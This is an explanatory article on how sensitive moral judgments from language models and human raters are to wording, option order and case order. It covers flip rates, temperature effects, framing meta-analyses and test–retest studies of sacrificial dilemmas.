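# Wording sensitivity of moral judgments in language models and human raters

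## What counts as the same moral question, and how stability is measured

People and language models sometimes give a different moral verdict when only the wording of the question changes. Survey researchers have studied this in people for decades. In the past few years, other researchers have run the same kind of test on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The results matter because developers use moral verdicts from both people and models to train newer models.

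Here is a small case in a starting form, followed by four changes to it.

| Form | Text | Answer of a judge who accepts the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Starting form | A man has heart surgery tomorrow. He asks his daughter how his dog is. The dog died yesterday, but she says it is fine. Was this (A) acceptable or (B) unacceptable? | A |
| Reworded | On the eve of his heart operation, a man wants to know from his daughter how his dog is doing. She tells him it is fine, although it died the day before. Was this (A) acceptable or (B) unacceptable? | A |
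| Options swapped | Same story as the starting form. Was this (A) unacceptable or (B) acceptable? | B |
| Yes–no question reversed | Same story. "Was this unacceptable?" instead of "Was this acceptable?" | "No" instead of "yes" |
| Translated | Ein Mann hat morgen eine Herzoperation. Er fragt seine Tochter, wie es seinem Hund geht. Der Hund ist gestern gestorben, aber sie sagt, es gehe ihm gut. War das (A) akzeptabel oder (B) inakzeptabel? | A |

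A judge who thinks the lie was wrong gives the opposite answer in every row. Even without knowing which of the two judges is right, you can tell that a judge who answers A both in the starting form and after the swap is inconsistent.

*Equivalent forms* are two versions of a question that describe the same case and choice, so a judge with a settled view should give the same substantive answer to both. *Wording sensitivity* is the tendency of a judgment to change between equivalent forms, and a *framing effect* is a systematic shift in one direction caused by the form. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman called the underlying requirement *invariance*: if a decision maker would, on reflection, recognise two descriptions as the same problem, the descriptions should lead to the same choice even without that reflection. They wrote that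 invariance is so basic that theories of choice usually assume it without stating it, and showed that people often violate it.

### How a model and a person give a verdict

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks one. The *temperature* setting controls how random this choice is. At 0 the program always picks the most likely token, while at 1 it picks each token with the probability the model computed for it.

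A temperature between 0 and 1 boosts the likelier answer, sometimes by a lot. Suppose a model gives "acceptable" an 85% chance and "unacceptable" 15% as the next word, odds of about 5.7 to 1. Temperature raises those odds to the power 1/T. At 0.4 they become about 76 to 1, so the model answers "acceptable" 98.7% of the time and looks nearly unanimous across repeated runs. Flip counts measured at different temperatures therefore can't be compared directly, and studies use different temperatures. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 0.4, while *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) used 1.

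Models often give their verdict somewhere in a longer reply, so its probability can't be read from a single token. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) estimated it by repeated sampling. They put each scenario to 28 models in six forms (three templates, each with the two actions in either order), sampled several replies per form at temperature 1, and used the share of replies favouring each action as the model's probability of choosing it. This separates a model's uncertainty within one form from the variation in its answers between forms. A model can be confident within every form and still contradict itself between forms, a pattern Scherrer and colleagues found hard to interpret as a belief.

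A *human rater*, a person whose judgments researchers or developers collect, usually answers once. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it". They gave the same people the same dilemmas six to eight days later, changing the characters' names so that fewer participants would remember them. They counted any change of rating as a shift, and a change that crossed the midpoint as a reversal. A reversal is the closest human equivalent of a model changing its verdict.

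A person presumably also has some probability of answering "acceptable" on a given day, but it is much harder to measure. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) collected 60 answers per scenario from each model in separate sessions, whereas a person asked 60 times would remember the earlier answers. A person may also change their mind for a good reason from one week to the next, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong do not count as a defect. A model that starts each session afresh has learned nothing between sessions that could give it such a reason.

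Verdicts from human raters and from language models can both serve as training labels. Developers commonly train a model on records of which of two answers a judge preferred. Human raters supplied those preferences for OpenAI's InstructGPT. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a *model labeler*, a language model whose judgments serve as labels, supplies many of them using written principles, an arrangement known as AI feedback. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, count human feedback and AI feedback among the leading approaches to aligning models with human values.

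### Counting the changes

The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the verdict differs between two forms. It means little on its own, because an unsure judge will also change verdicts when the same wording is repeated. The baseline for the flip rate is therefore the *repeat disagreement*, the share of cases in which the verdict differs between repeats of the same wording. The *directional shift* is the signed change in the share of "acceptable" verdicts from one form to the other.

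A little algebra ties the three together. Let p₁ be the chance that a judge says "acceptable" under form 1 and p₂ the chance under form 2, and let each answer be independent of the others. The judge flips by saying "acceptable" to form 1 only, or to form 2 only:

flip rate = p₁(1−p₂) + p₂(1−p₁) = p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂

Two askings of form 1 disagree with probability 2p₁(1−p₁), and two askings of form 2 with probability 2p₂(1−p₂). The average of these is:

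repeat disagreement = p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − p₁² − p₂²

Subtract the second line from the first:

excess = p₁² − 2p₁p₂ + p₂² = (p₁−p₂)²

So the flip rate exceeds the floor by exactly the square of the directional shift. The square of a small shift is much smaller than the shift itself, so flip counts understate small shifts. For example, if p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.85, the flip rate is 0.185 and the repeat disagreement is 0.175. The new wording has made the judge ten percentage points less likely to accept the act, but the flip rate is only one percentage point above the floor.

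Over 2,000 cases like this one, the judge flips 370 times when the framing changes, but it would flip about 350 times even if the framing stayed the same. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about 17, so the total barely shows the framing effect. The effect is much clearer in the direction of the flips, because 285 go from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" and only 85 go the other way. That net movement of 200 is about ten times what chance would produce.

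A judge with no noise, such as a model at temperature 0 that gives the same answer every time, has to flip at least 200 of the 2,000 cases to produce the same ten-point shift, and its floor is zero. At that minimum, the noisy judge has a higher raw flip rate (18.5% against 10%) but a much smaller excess over the floor (1% against 10%), even though the wording shifted both judges by ten points. Flip counts can therefore make either noisy human raters or low-temperature models look more sensitive to wording, depending on whether the floor is subtracted. The directional shift is also the bigger concern for developers using the judgments as training labels, because random disagreement tends to average out over many labels and a consistent shift does not.

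The directional shift can also miss an effect, because opposite changes cancel out. If a rewording pushes half the cases 30 points up and the other half 30 points down, the average shift is zero while the excess flip rate is 0.09, so a study needs both numbers.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment shows how much a conclusion can depend on the noise floor, the rate at which a model's verdict changes when the text does not. They had four models judge 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, before and after small edits such as changing the time of day or removing a sentence. The edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts. On the unedited posts, the models disagreed with themselves 8.3% of the time on average, from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva concluded that the edits had little effect beyond noise. Their noise floor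 is probably too high, because it counts the posts on which three runs were not unanimous. When a verdict wavers between two options, three runs fail to agree 1.5 times as often as two runs do. A floor based on two runs would be nearer 5.5% on average and 2.6% for GPT-4.1, while the edits flipped 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts. The edits therefore likely did change some verdicts, but the flips were about equally common in both directions, so there is little sign of a framing effect.

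Stability doesn't show that a verdict is right, since a judge who called every act acceptable would never change their verdict. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) makes the same distinction. It measures consistency by whether verdicts flip when the order of the answer options is reversed, and validity by other tests, such as whether a model resists siding with the person telling the story.

### When two wordings ask the same thing

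Everything above assumes that somebody has correctly judged which forms are equivalent. The psychologists Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality* (2008), argue that the usual standard, logical equivalence, is the wrong one. "80% of patients survive" and "20% of patients die" are true in the same circumstances, but a listener also learns which phrase the speaker chose, and that choice can carry information.

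Sher and McKenzie's argument applies Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treatment has a 50% chance of being better than the usual one, and that doctors quote its survival rate rather than its mortality rate 70% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it isn't. A patient who hears the survival rate should then put the chance that the treatment is better at about 64%, and a patient who hears the mortality rate should put it at about 33%. The two patients could reasonably choose differently. Sher and McKenzie therefore require *information equivalence*, which means that two forms count as the same only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise the same possibility for ground beef sold as "75% lean" or "25% fat", since shoppers may infer from either label what ground beef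 is normally like. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, also discuss incomplete preferences, where a person has no settled ranking of the options that the wording could disturb.

Language models plausibly pick up such hints too, since they learn from text in which people chose their words for reasons. If so, some of their wording sensitivity is competent reading. This justifies sensitivity to some changes more than others. Swapping options A and B conveys very little information, though a reader might take the first option as the default. Reversing a yes–no question changes the meaning almost as little, but a person can fail to approve of something without opposing it, and Huang calls the two versions only "intended complements". Retelling a first-person story in the third person is more likely to change the meaning. Van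 Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that even their "content-preserving" rewrites can alter how deliberate an act looks or how close the people in it seem.

Some changes in wording also change the moral question. Sauter and Schirmer replaced anonymous hostages with "your family" and tested whether models became more willing to break a rule to save them. Most models did, but many people hold that family ties matter morally, so a changed answer is not a sign of instability.

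Measured stability depends heavily on what researchers count as the same moral question. Nokhiz and colleagues wrote three versions of each scenario that they call morally equivalent, though the versions could reflect "slightly different moral tensions". They turned the replies into logical statements and found contradictions in up to 78% of pairs. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used ten pairs that differ only in surface wording, and each of its five models gave the same verdict on both versions in nine or ten pairs. Part of the gap comes from the models, which were small in the first study and much more capable in the second, and ten pairs leave a margin of about 20 percentage points either way. The 78% figure is also not a rate of verdict flips between paraphrases, because it includes contradictions between replies to scenarios that may raise slightly different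 tensions.

Researchers usually check that differently worded versions ask the same question by having people read them. For *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 write the paraphrases and then read all the English ones themselves. They removed three of the 657 on controversial topics, including a pair in which "Should the government provide a path to citizenship" had become "Is it the government's responsibility to offer" one. They also asked 546 annotators whether sets of paraphrases in the original languages were all "asking the same thing", and the annotators said yes more often than chance, which is a low bar. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers audit 100 rewrites. Both found the core conflict intact in all 100, but one flagged unintended changes in 19 rewrites and the other in 8, and they agreed on which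 ones no more than chance would predict. People can easily tell that two texts tell the same story, but they are much less reliable at spotting the small differences that might change a verdict.

### Three grades of human comparison

Whether a model is steadier than a person depends on what the people did, and the evidence comes in three grades.

In a *matched* comparison, people and models answer the same items under the same change of form. In the preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder put 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to three families of models. Moore and colleagues had 81 people each answer every paraphrase of the questions they got, which shows how consistent each person is. However, a person who meets the same question several times in one survey may notice and answer alike on purpose. Sauter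 and Schirmer avoided that by showing each of 132 people only one version of a scenario and pooling the answers. Pooled answers give a directional shift but no flip rate, because nobody saw both versions.

In a *borrowed* comparison, researchers test the models themselves and take the human figures from an earlier study. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact wording of dilemmas that earlier studies had given to people. It used the public web pages, with the temperature set by the companies. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025) compared many models' choices about whom a self-driving car should spare with established human preferences. Borrowing avoids the need to recruit new participants, but the human answers often come from a single form of the question, so researchers can't tell from them how much people's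 answers would change under another. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers, so a model's apparent distance from people can depend on which labels the experimenter used. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments did not hold up.

Many experiments have no human comparison. Only models judged van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten posts. Huang plots human choice rates from older studies beside the models' scores, but only as context, and no people answered the reversed and reordered questions. These results can show that a model is unstable, but not that it is less stable than a person would be.

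## How far people's moral judgments move with wording and order

Psychologists have measured framing effects in people for more than forty years, mostly with a small set of life-and-death puzzles. The best known is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman introduced in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Participants chose between two programs to fight a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read the same outcomes described as deaths. In that version, 400 people would die under the first program, while the second carried a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% of participants preferred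 the first program, compared with 22% when they were described as deaths.

### What separate groups can show

In this *between-subjects* design, each person sees only one wording and the researchers compare groups. If people are assigned to wordings at random, the wording is the only systematic difference between the groups, so the 50-percentage-point gap is a sound measure of the directional shift. Like Sauter and Schirmer's pooled answers, this design doesn't give a flip rate.

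The two percentages do put limits on the flip rate, though. Let *a* be the share of people who would pick the sure program under one wording, *b* the share who would pick it under the other, and *x* the share who would pick it under both. Then the share who would change their answer is:

(a − x) + (b − x) = a + b − 2x

In the disease problem, 72% of people choose the sure program when they read about lives saved, and 22% choose it when they read about deaths. The share of people whose answer would change with the wording must be at least the difference between these figures, or 50%. It could be as high as 94% if nobody would choose the sure program under both wordings. But then 22% of people would choose it only after reading about deaths, and it's hard to see why so many would react in the opposite direction from most, so the true figure is probably well below 94%. It is also probably above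 50%, because some people waver between answers whatever the wording, and wavering moves people in both directions.

We also can't tell from the data which people's choices depended on the wording. Of every 72 people who chose the sure program after reading about lives saved, at least 50 would have chosen the gamble if they had read about deaths instead. So each of those 72 has, on average, at least a 69% chance of having a preference that depends on the wording.

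### "Kill", "save" and the order of the cases

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, ran a similar test on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person. More people agreed with diverting the trolley when the question described this as saving the five than as killing the one, although both versions made clear that one person would die and five would live.

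In another study, Petrinovich and O'Neill varied the order in which people were given several dilemmas. Order affected judgments when all the dilemmas were of one kind but had no major effect in two other series. They concluded that the effects of wording and order were "not always large nor did they always appear", and later work has largely supported this.

A case-order effect is odder than a wording effect because the text of each case stays the same and only the case before it differs. (The order of answer options within a question is a separate matter.) Someone with settled views should reach the same pair of verdicts in either order, even if the earlier case gives them a legitimate reason to see the later one differently, because by the end they have read both.

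Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested the effect of order on professional philosophers, academics from other fields, and non-academics. One pair of cases was Switch, the diversion case above, and Push, in which the bystander stops the trolley by shoving a heavy man in front of it. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Among philosophers, 54% gave the two acts the same rating when Switch came first, and 73% did when Push came first. Among non-academics, the figures were 53% and 68%. Order affected the 91 philosophers with a doctorate and a competence in ethics as much as everyone else, with figures of 50% and 75%.

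People who have just condemned pushing a man in front of a trolley tend to lower their rating of diverting the trolley to match, but people who have just accepted diverting it don't become more accepting of pushing. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, proposed that order affects only acts that people normally find acceptable, and only when they found the case immediately before unacceptable. In their experiment, 32% of participants said that the trolley should not be diverted when the series began with the most agreeable case, and 68% said so when it began with the least agreeable. For pushing the man, the figures were 76% and 80%. Only 25 people saw each order, so the effect sizes are rough, but the pattern fits what Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in a much larger sample.

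That bigger sample comes from a follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, which tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. On average they rated Switch 3.2 out of 7 for badness when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The follow-up also included the disease problem and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown. Philosophers chose the gamble 79% of the time when the options mentioned deaths and 32% of the time when they mentioned lives saved. The other group chose it 83% and 43% of the time. These shifts of 47 and 40 points are close to the 50 that Tversky and Kahneman found, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

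Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether wording and order had less effect on some philosophers than on others. Judgments shifted no less among those who said they knew the puzzles, claimed expertise on them, or said their opinion had been stable beforehand. A forced pause for reflection didn't help either. Philosophers had hoped that training would protect their intuitions, an idea known as the *expertise defence*. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later studies have confirmed the 2012 findings against it.

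The follow-up also gives some evidence on whether the two wordings of the disease problem are equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as *at least* 200 and "400 people will die" as at least 400, which would make it sensible to switch programs when the wording changes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that, if so, each wording should produce the same pattern of choices wherever it appears. But preferences were closer to fifty-fifty on the second of two such problems, after people had seen the opposite wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman allowed that some other rational explanation might still work.

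The Doctrine of the Double Effect is the principle that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing them as a side effect, which would justify treating Push and Switch differently. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reported that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first, compared with 46% after seeing Push first. This difference did not hold up in the larger follow-up, where the figures were 59% and 62%. Case order reliably changes judgments about particular cases, but its effect on general principles is doubtful.

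### How often a judgment survives reframing

A large framing effect in one famous puzzle is weak evidence about moral judgment in general, so Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, collected studies that asked for explicit moral verdicts and calculated how often the framing would have changed them. In one study, participants read about a man who lies to sell a car with a known defect, once to a stranger and once to a friend. The lie to the friend was judged worse by 88% of participants when it came last, but by only 66% when it came first. Demaree-Cotton took the 22-point difference as a 22% chance that the order had determined a person's judgment, leaving a 78% chance that it hadn't. Across thirty significant effects, the chance that the framing hadn't determined the judgment averaged 80%.

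The trouble is that the difference between two groups is only the *minimum* share of people who would change. Demaree-Cotton assumed that nobody moves against the general drift, and between-subjects data can't confirm that. Using the formula above, the range is sometimes narrow and sometimes enormous:

| Judgment | Agree, one order | Agree, other order | Least share who change | Greatest share who change |
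|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting the trolley is acceptable | 94% | 78% | 16% | 28% |
| Lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger | 88% | 66% | 22% | 46% |
| The trolley should not be diverted | 32% | 68% | 36% | 100% |
| Killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect (non-academics) | 46% | 53% | 7% | 99% |

Group figures constrain the flip rate quite well when nearly everyone agrees, but hardly at all when opinion divides evenly. The greatest possible share of flipped judgments, averaged over all thirty effects, is 69%, so on average between 31% and 80% of judgments stay the same. A figure as low as 31% would require large numbers of people to move in opposite directions for no obvious reason, so the true figure is surely closer to 80% than to 31%. But Demaree-Cotton presents 80% as an estimate, when it is the ceiling for these thirty effects.

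The average leaves out twelve comparisons in which the frame made no significant difference, and including them would raise it to about 84%. The collection consists almost entirely of order effects. Only four of the thirty involve a change of wording, and all four replace a named character such as "Jim" or "John" with "you". Demaree-Cotton argues that this change is morally relevant and therefore not a frame.

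### The pooled size of wording effects

The main source on wording effects is *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Valence framing means describing the same outcome positively (lives saved) or negatively (lives lost). The paper reports effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

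The pooled effect across the between-subjects studies was *d* = 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). By a standard conversion, if people are evenly divided overall on a yes-or-no verdict, an effect of this size means about 61% agree under one wording and 39% under the other. The same conversion gives a *d* of about 1.2 for Tversky and Kahneman's original result, more than twice the pooled effect.

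Even 0.50 is probably too high. The smaller studies in the collection reported larger effects, and many results fell right at the threshold of statistical significance, which suggests that weak results went unpublished. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this using trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary studies until the spread of results is symmetrical. It added 93 studies and cut the effect to 0.22, or roughly 55% against 45%. But trim-and-fill attributes all of the asymmetry to missing studies, and there can be other causes. The low figure also may not apply everywhere, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger study, with about 1,400 participants, found an effect above 1 on this kind of problem.

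The effects also vary widely between studies. McDonald and colleagues' estimate of this variance implies that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.1 to 1.1, before any correction for publication bias. They tested several possible explanations, but these accounted for little of the variation. Effects didn't differ significantly between students and non-students, online and in-person studies, or life-and-death cases and milder ones. The original disease problem gave a somewhat larger effect than the other problems (0.55 against 0.46).

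By McDonald and colleagues' count, 207 of the 243 effect sizes they pooled came from the disease problem or a modified version of it. The disease problem asks people which program they would "favor", and Demaree-Cotton excluded it because choosing a policy is not the same as judging an act right or wrong. McDonald and colleagues also meant to exclude studies that asked only for a choice or preference, but they counted decisions about other people's lives as moral judgments. Excluding the disease problem, as Demaree-Cotton did, removes most of the evidence on valence framing.

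### Whether framing makes moral intuitions unreliable

Philosophers care about these numbers because of an argument by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of McDonald's co-authors. Moral intuitionists hold that some moral beliefs are justified without supporting inference. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that a belief isn't justified in that way if we ought to know that it comes from an unreliable process. If someone would call an act wrong under one description and right under a morally equivalent description, one of the two verdicts is mistaken. Experiments show that this happens in many circumstances, and we ought to know that it does. He concludes that moral intuitions need independent support in those circumstances.

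Demaree-Cotton accepts the point about unreliable processes but denies that framing effects alone make a process unreliable. Reliability depends on how likely errors are, and we trust eyesight even though it makes some mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unacceptable error rate was 45%. If framing changes about 20% of judgments, and only in dilemmas already known to be vulnerable to it, intuitions in general look much more reliable than that. Demaree-Cotton adds that people probably hold firmer views on everyday questions, where framing should have less effect, but says this still needs testing.

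McDonald and colleagues correctly object, for the reason given above, that a difference between groups isn't the probability that a random person's judgment depends on the frame. But the objection matters less than it seems to, because when a person changes their verdict between two equivalent forms, only one of the two verdicts is wrong. If both forms are equally common, the error rate due to framing is therefore half the flip rate. For Demaree-Cotton's thirty effects, that error rate is at least 10% and at most 34%, so even the upper bound is below 45%. For the disease problem, it is between 25% and 47%.

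The pooled numbers support Demaree-Cotton on the general question. A typical reframing shifts verdicts by between 10 and 22 points, which is consistent with most judgments staying the same. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument still works for particular cases, such as the disease problem and Switch when it follows Push. Two considerations could strengthen that argument more generally. Real situations may apply several frames at once, and nobody had measured their combined effect when Demaree-Cotton wrote. People can also keep a verdict but lose confidence in it. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing changes how strong intuitions are, even where it doesn't change their direction.

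Showing the same people both versions is the obvious way to find out how many change their judgments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing and concluded that the results strengthen the case against "some of our moral judgments". This claim is narrower and better supported than the original argument's.

### The human figures a comparison with models needs

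The directional shift in the disease problem is the most reliable human figure for judging whether a language model is steadier than a person. It is around 40 to 50 points in large studies that use the classic wording. The effect of case order is also usable, and it shifts the share of people who rate Push and Switch alike by about 15 to 25 points. To test a model for this order effect, researchers must put both cases in one conversation, because otherwise the model has no earlier case to be influenced by.

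The human flip rate is much harder to find. Only 19 of the 109 articles that McDonald and colleagues collected showed the same people both wordings. The pooled effect in those 19 articles was *d* = 0.67, but this *d* divides by the spread of the individual changes, so it can't be compared with the 0.50 from separate groups. Neither effect size measures how many people reversed their verdict.

A proper comparison also needs a baseline for how often people change their judgments when asked the same question again. Test–retest studies give this for some sacrificial dilemmas, but not for the same people and items tested with reframed wording.

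Psychologists mostly test pairs of wordings that they expect to change people's judgments, like "saved" and "die". Many of the model studies instead use paraphrases that the researchers hope are neutral, often of everyday stories. Comparing a model's flip rate on neutral paraphrases with a human shift on the disease problem would unfairly favor the model, and human data on neutral paraphrases of ordinary moral cases are scarce. The verdict word also affects judgments. *Wording effects in moral judgments*, which used 15 short stories, found that people were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Those words differ in meaning, so this isn't strictly a framing effect, but a human baseline for "wrong" still can't be used for "acceptable".

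The published averages don't show how the shifts are spread across people. Demaree-Cotton points out that a 20% figure could mean that everybody's judgment follows the frame a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people follow it every time. If a fifth of people always follow the frame, a developer who collects labels from human raters could show each rater a few questions in both forms to identify the ones to leave out. If everybody follows it some of the time, there would be nobody to remove, and the developer would have to balance the wording of the questions instead.

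## Asking people and models the same question twice

For people, the baseline for a flip rate comes from *test–retest* studies, which measure how well a person's answers match the same person's answers on a later occasion. For models, researchers send the same question again. The two procedures measure somewhat different things.

### People asked again after a week

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people online and kept the 288 who came back a week later and passed an attention check both times. Nearly all were British. Each person judged six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, including one about pushing a man in front of a trolley (called Footbridge here). They saw the dilemmas in the same order both weeks, so a change in order can't explain why their answers changed.

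| Dilemma | Correlation between weeks | Rating changed | Rating crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Average | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

The correlation measures whether people keep their places relative to one another, so it misses any shift that everyone makes together. A correlation of 0.66 is usually taken to mean that about two-thirds of the variation in ratings reflects lasting differences between people, and the rest reflects whatever changed between the weeks. The correlation also depends on how much people disagree to begin with. If nearly everyone condemns an act, ratings vary little between people, which can lower the correlation. This is probably why Transplant has a below-average correlation even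 though its ratings changed least.

The 49% counts any change of rating, including a move from 2 to 3. The average change was 1.9 points. About half of the changes (24% of all ratings) stayed on the same side of the scale, which may just mean that people expressed the same opinion slightly differently. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint, labelled "Neither". The remaining 14% went from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the width of the scale, so most weren't small shifts around the middle.

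Reversals were spread across many people. Of the participants, 46% never reversed a verdict and 33% reversed exactly one of the six. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing each verdict, both figures would be about 40%, so reversals were only slightly more concentrated than they would be if everyone were equally likely to reverse. A developer who wanted more consistent human raters would find few erratic people to drop.

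Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round to see whether people had changed their minds for good reasons, since a reasoned change should last. People who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing again between the second and third. We would expect this if people usually give one answer and occasionally the other, because they would normally return to their usual answer after an unusual one. Fewer than one in five of the changes came from people who said they had changed their mind through thought or discussion. This evidence relies on people's memory of their own thinking, but it is consistent with the repeated reversals.

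### Earlier retests of moral judgment

The closest earlier study, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues, 2017), tested 122 adults. Participants said whether each of five sacrificial acts was appropriate, yes or no, and did so again at least eight days later. The correlation was also 0.66, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong present their result as a replication.

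The match is partly a coincidence, though. Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average answer over five dilemmas, while the later study correlated answers to each dilemma separately and then averaged the correlations. Averaging answers cancels out some of the changes on individual questions, so a correlation of 0.66 between averages implies less stable answers to each question. For example, someone who said yes to Footbridge and no to Transplant one week, and the opposite the next, would have the same average both times if their other answers didn't change.

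Retest correlations vary widely across other moral questionnaires. The correlation was 0.44 for the Moral Judgment Interview, which scores how people reason about dilemmas, and 0.72 for a shorter written test of moral reasoning. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks about general values such as fairness and loyalty, and the correlations for its five scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and from 0.46 to 0.75 in another. Sacrificial dilemmas are not unusually unstable by comparison. Most of these questionnaires add up several answers, so a single dilemma with a similar correlation may be more stable than a typical single question on them.

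These correlations compare differences between people, so they have no direct counterpart for a language model, which is a single respondent. The share of verdicts that reverse when the question is repeated can be compared between people and models.

### What temperature does to repeated verdicts

How often a model gives the same answer twice depends heavily on its temperature setting. The table shows the chance that two answers to the same question differ, for three invented models that lean towards "acceptable" by different amounts. The values come from the odds rule and the repeat-disagreement formula in the first section, assuming a one-word verdict.

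| Chance of "acceptable" at temperature 1 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.4 | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| 60% | 48% | 39% | 21% | 0% |
| 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

At temperature 0 all three models look equally steady, but the last one has almost no preference. If a slight rewording lowered its chance of saying "acceptable" from 51% to 49%, all its answers would change. A model at temperature 0 picks the likelier word each time, so identical answers don't show how far ahead that word is, or whether it would still be ahead under another wording.

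Huang tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). For 69% of question forms, the model gave exactly the same ratings when asked again. But its position on a dilemma, on a scale from −1 to 1, typically varied by about 0.35 between forms that asked the same thing. Repeating a single form would therefore have made its position look more stable than it was.

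### Doubt within one form and contradiction between forms

In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues built two measures to separate these cases and used them in a survey called MoralChoice. The survey had 687 scenarios with an obviously better option, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 without one, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die. Both measures are calculated from the probability that a model chooses each action under each of six question forms.

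The first measure, QF-E, is the model's average uncertainty within a form. It uses entropy, which for two options runs from 0 bits when the model always picks the same one to 1 bit when it picks each half the time:

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂ (1−p)

An 80–20 split has an entropy of about 0.7 bits. The second measure, QF-C, shows how consistently a model answers across question forms. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, to compare each form's probabilities with the average over all forms. QF-C is 1 minus the mean of these divergences, so a model that gives the same probabilities for every form scores 1.

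The two measures fit together exactly. If you average the model's probabilities over all the forms and take the entropy of the result, you get QF-E plus (1 − QF-C). A model's overall uncertainty is therefore the sum of its doubt within forms and its contradictions between them. Here are three invented models that each choose the first action half the time overall:

| Chance of choosing the first action | Doubt within a form (QF-E) | Consistency between forms (QF-C) |
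|---|---|---|
| 50% in all six forms | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% in three forms, 10% in the other three | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 100% in three forms, 0% in the other three | 0 | 0 |

Each model has an overall uncertainty of 1 bit, but for different reasons. The first is undecided under every form of the question. The third looks certain under each form, but its answer changes from one form to another, so repeating any one question would never reveal the problem.

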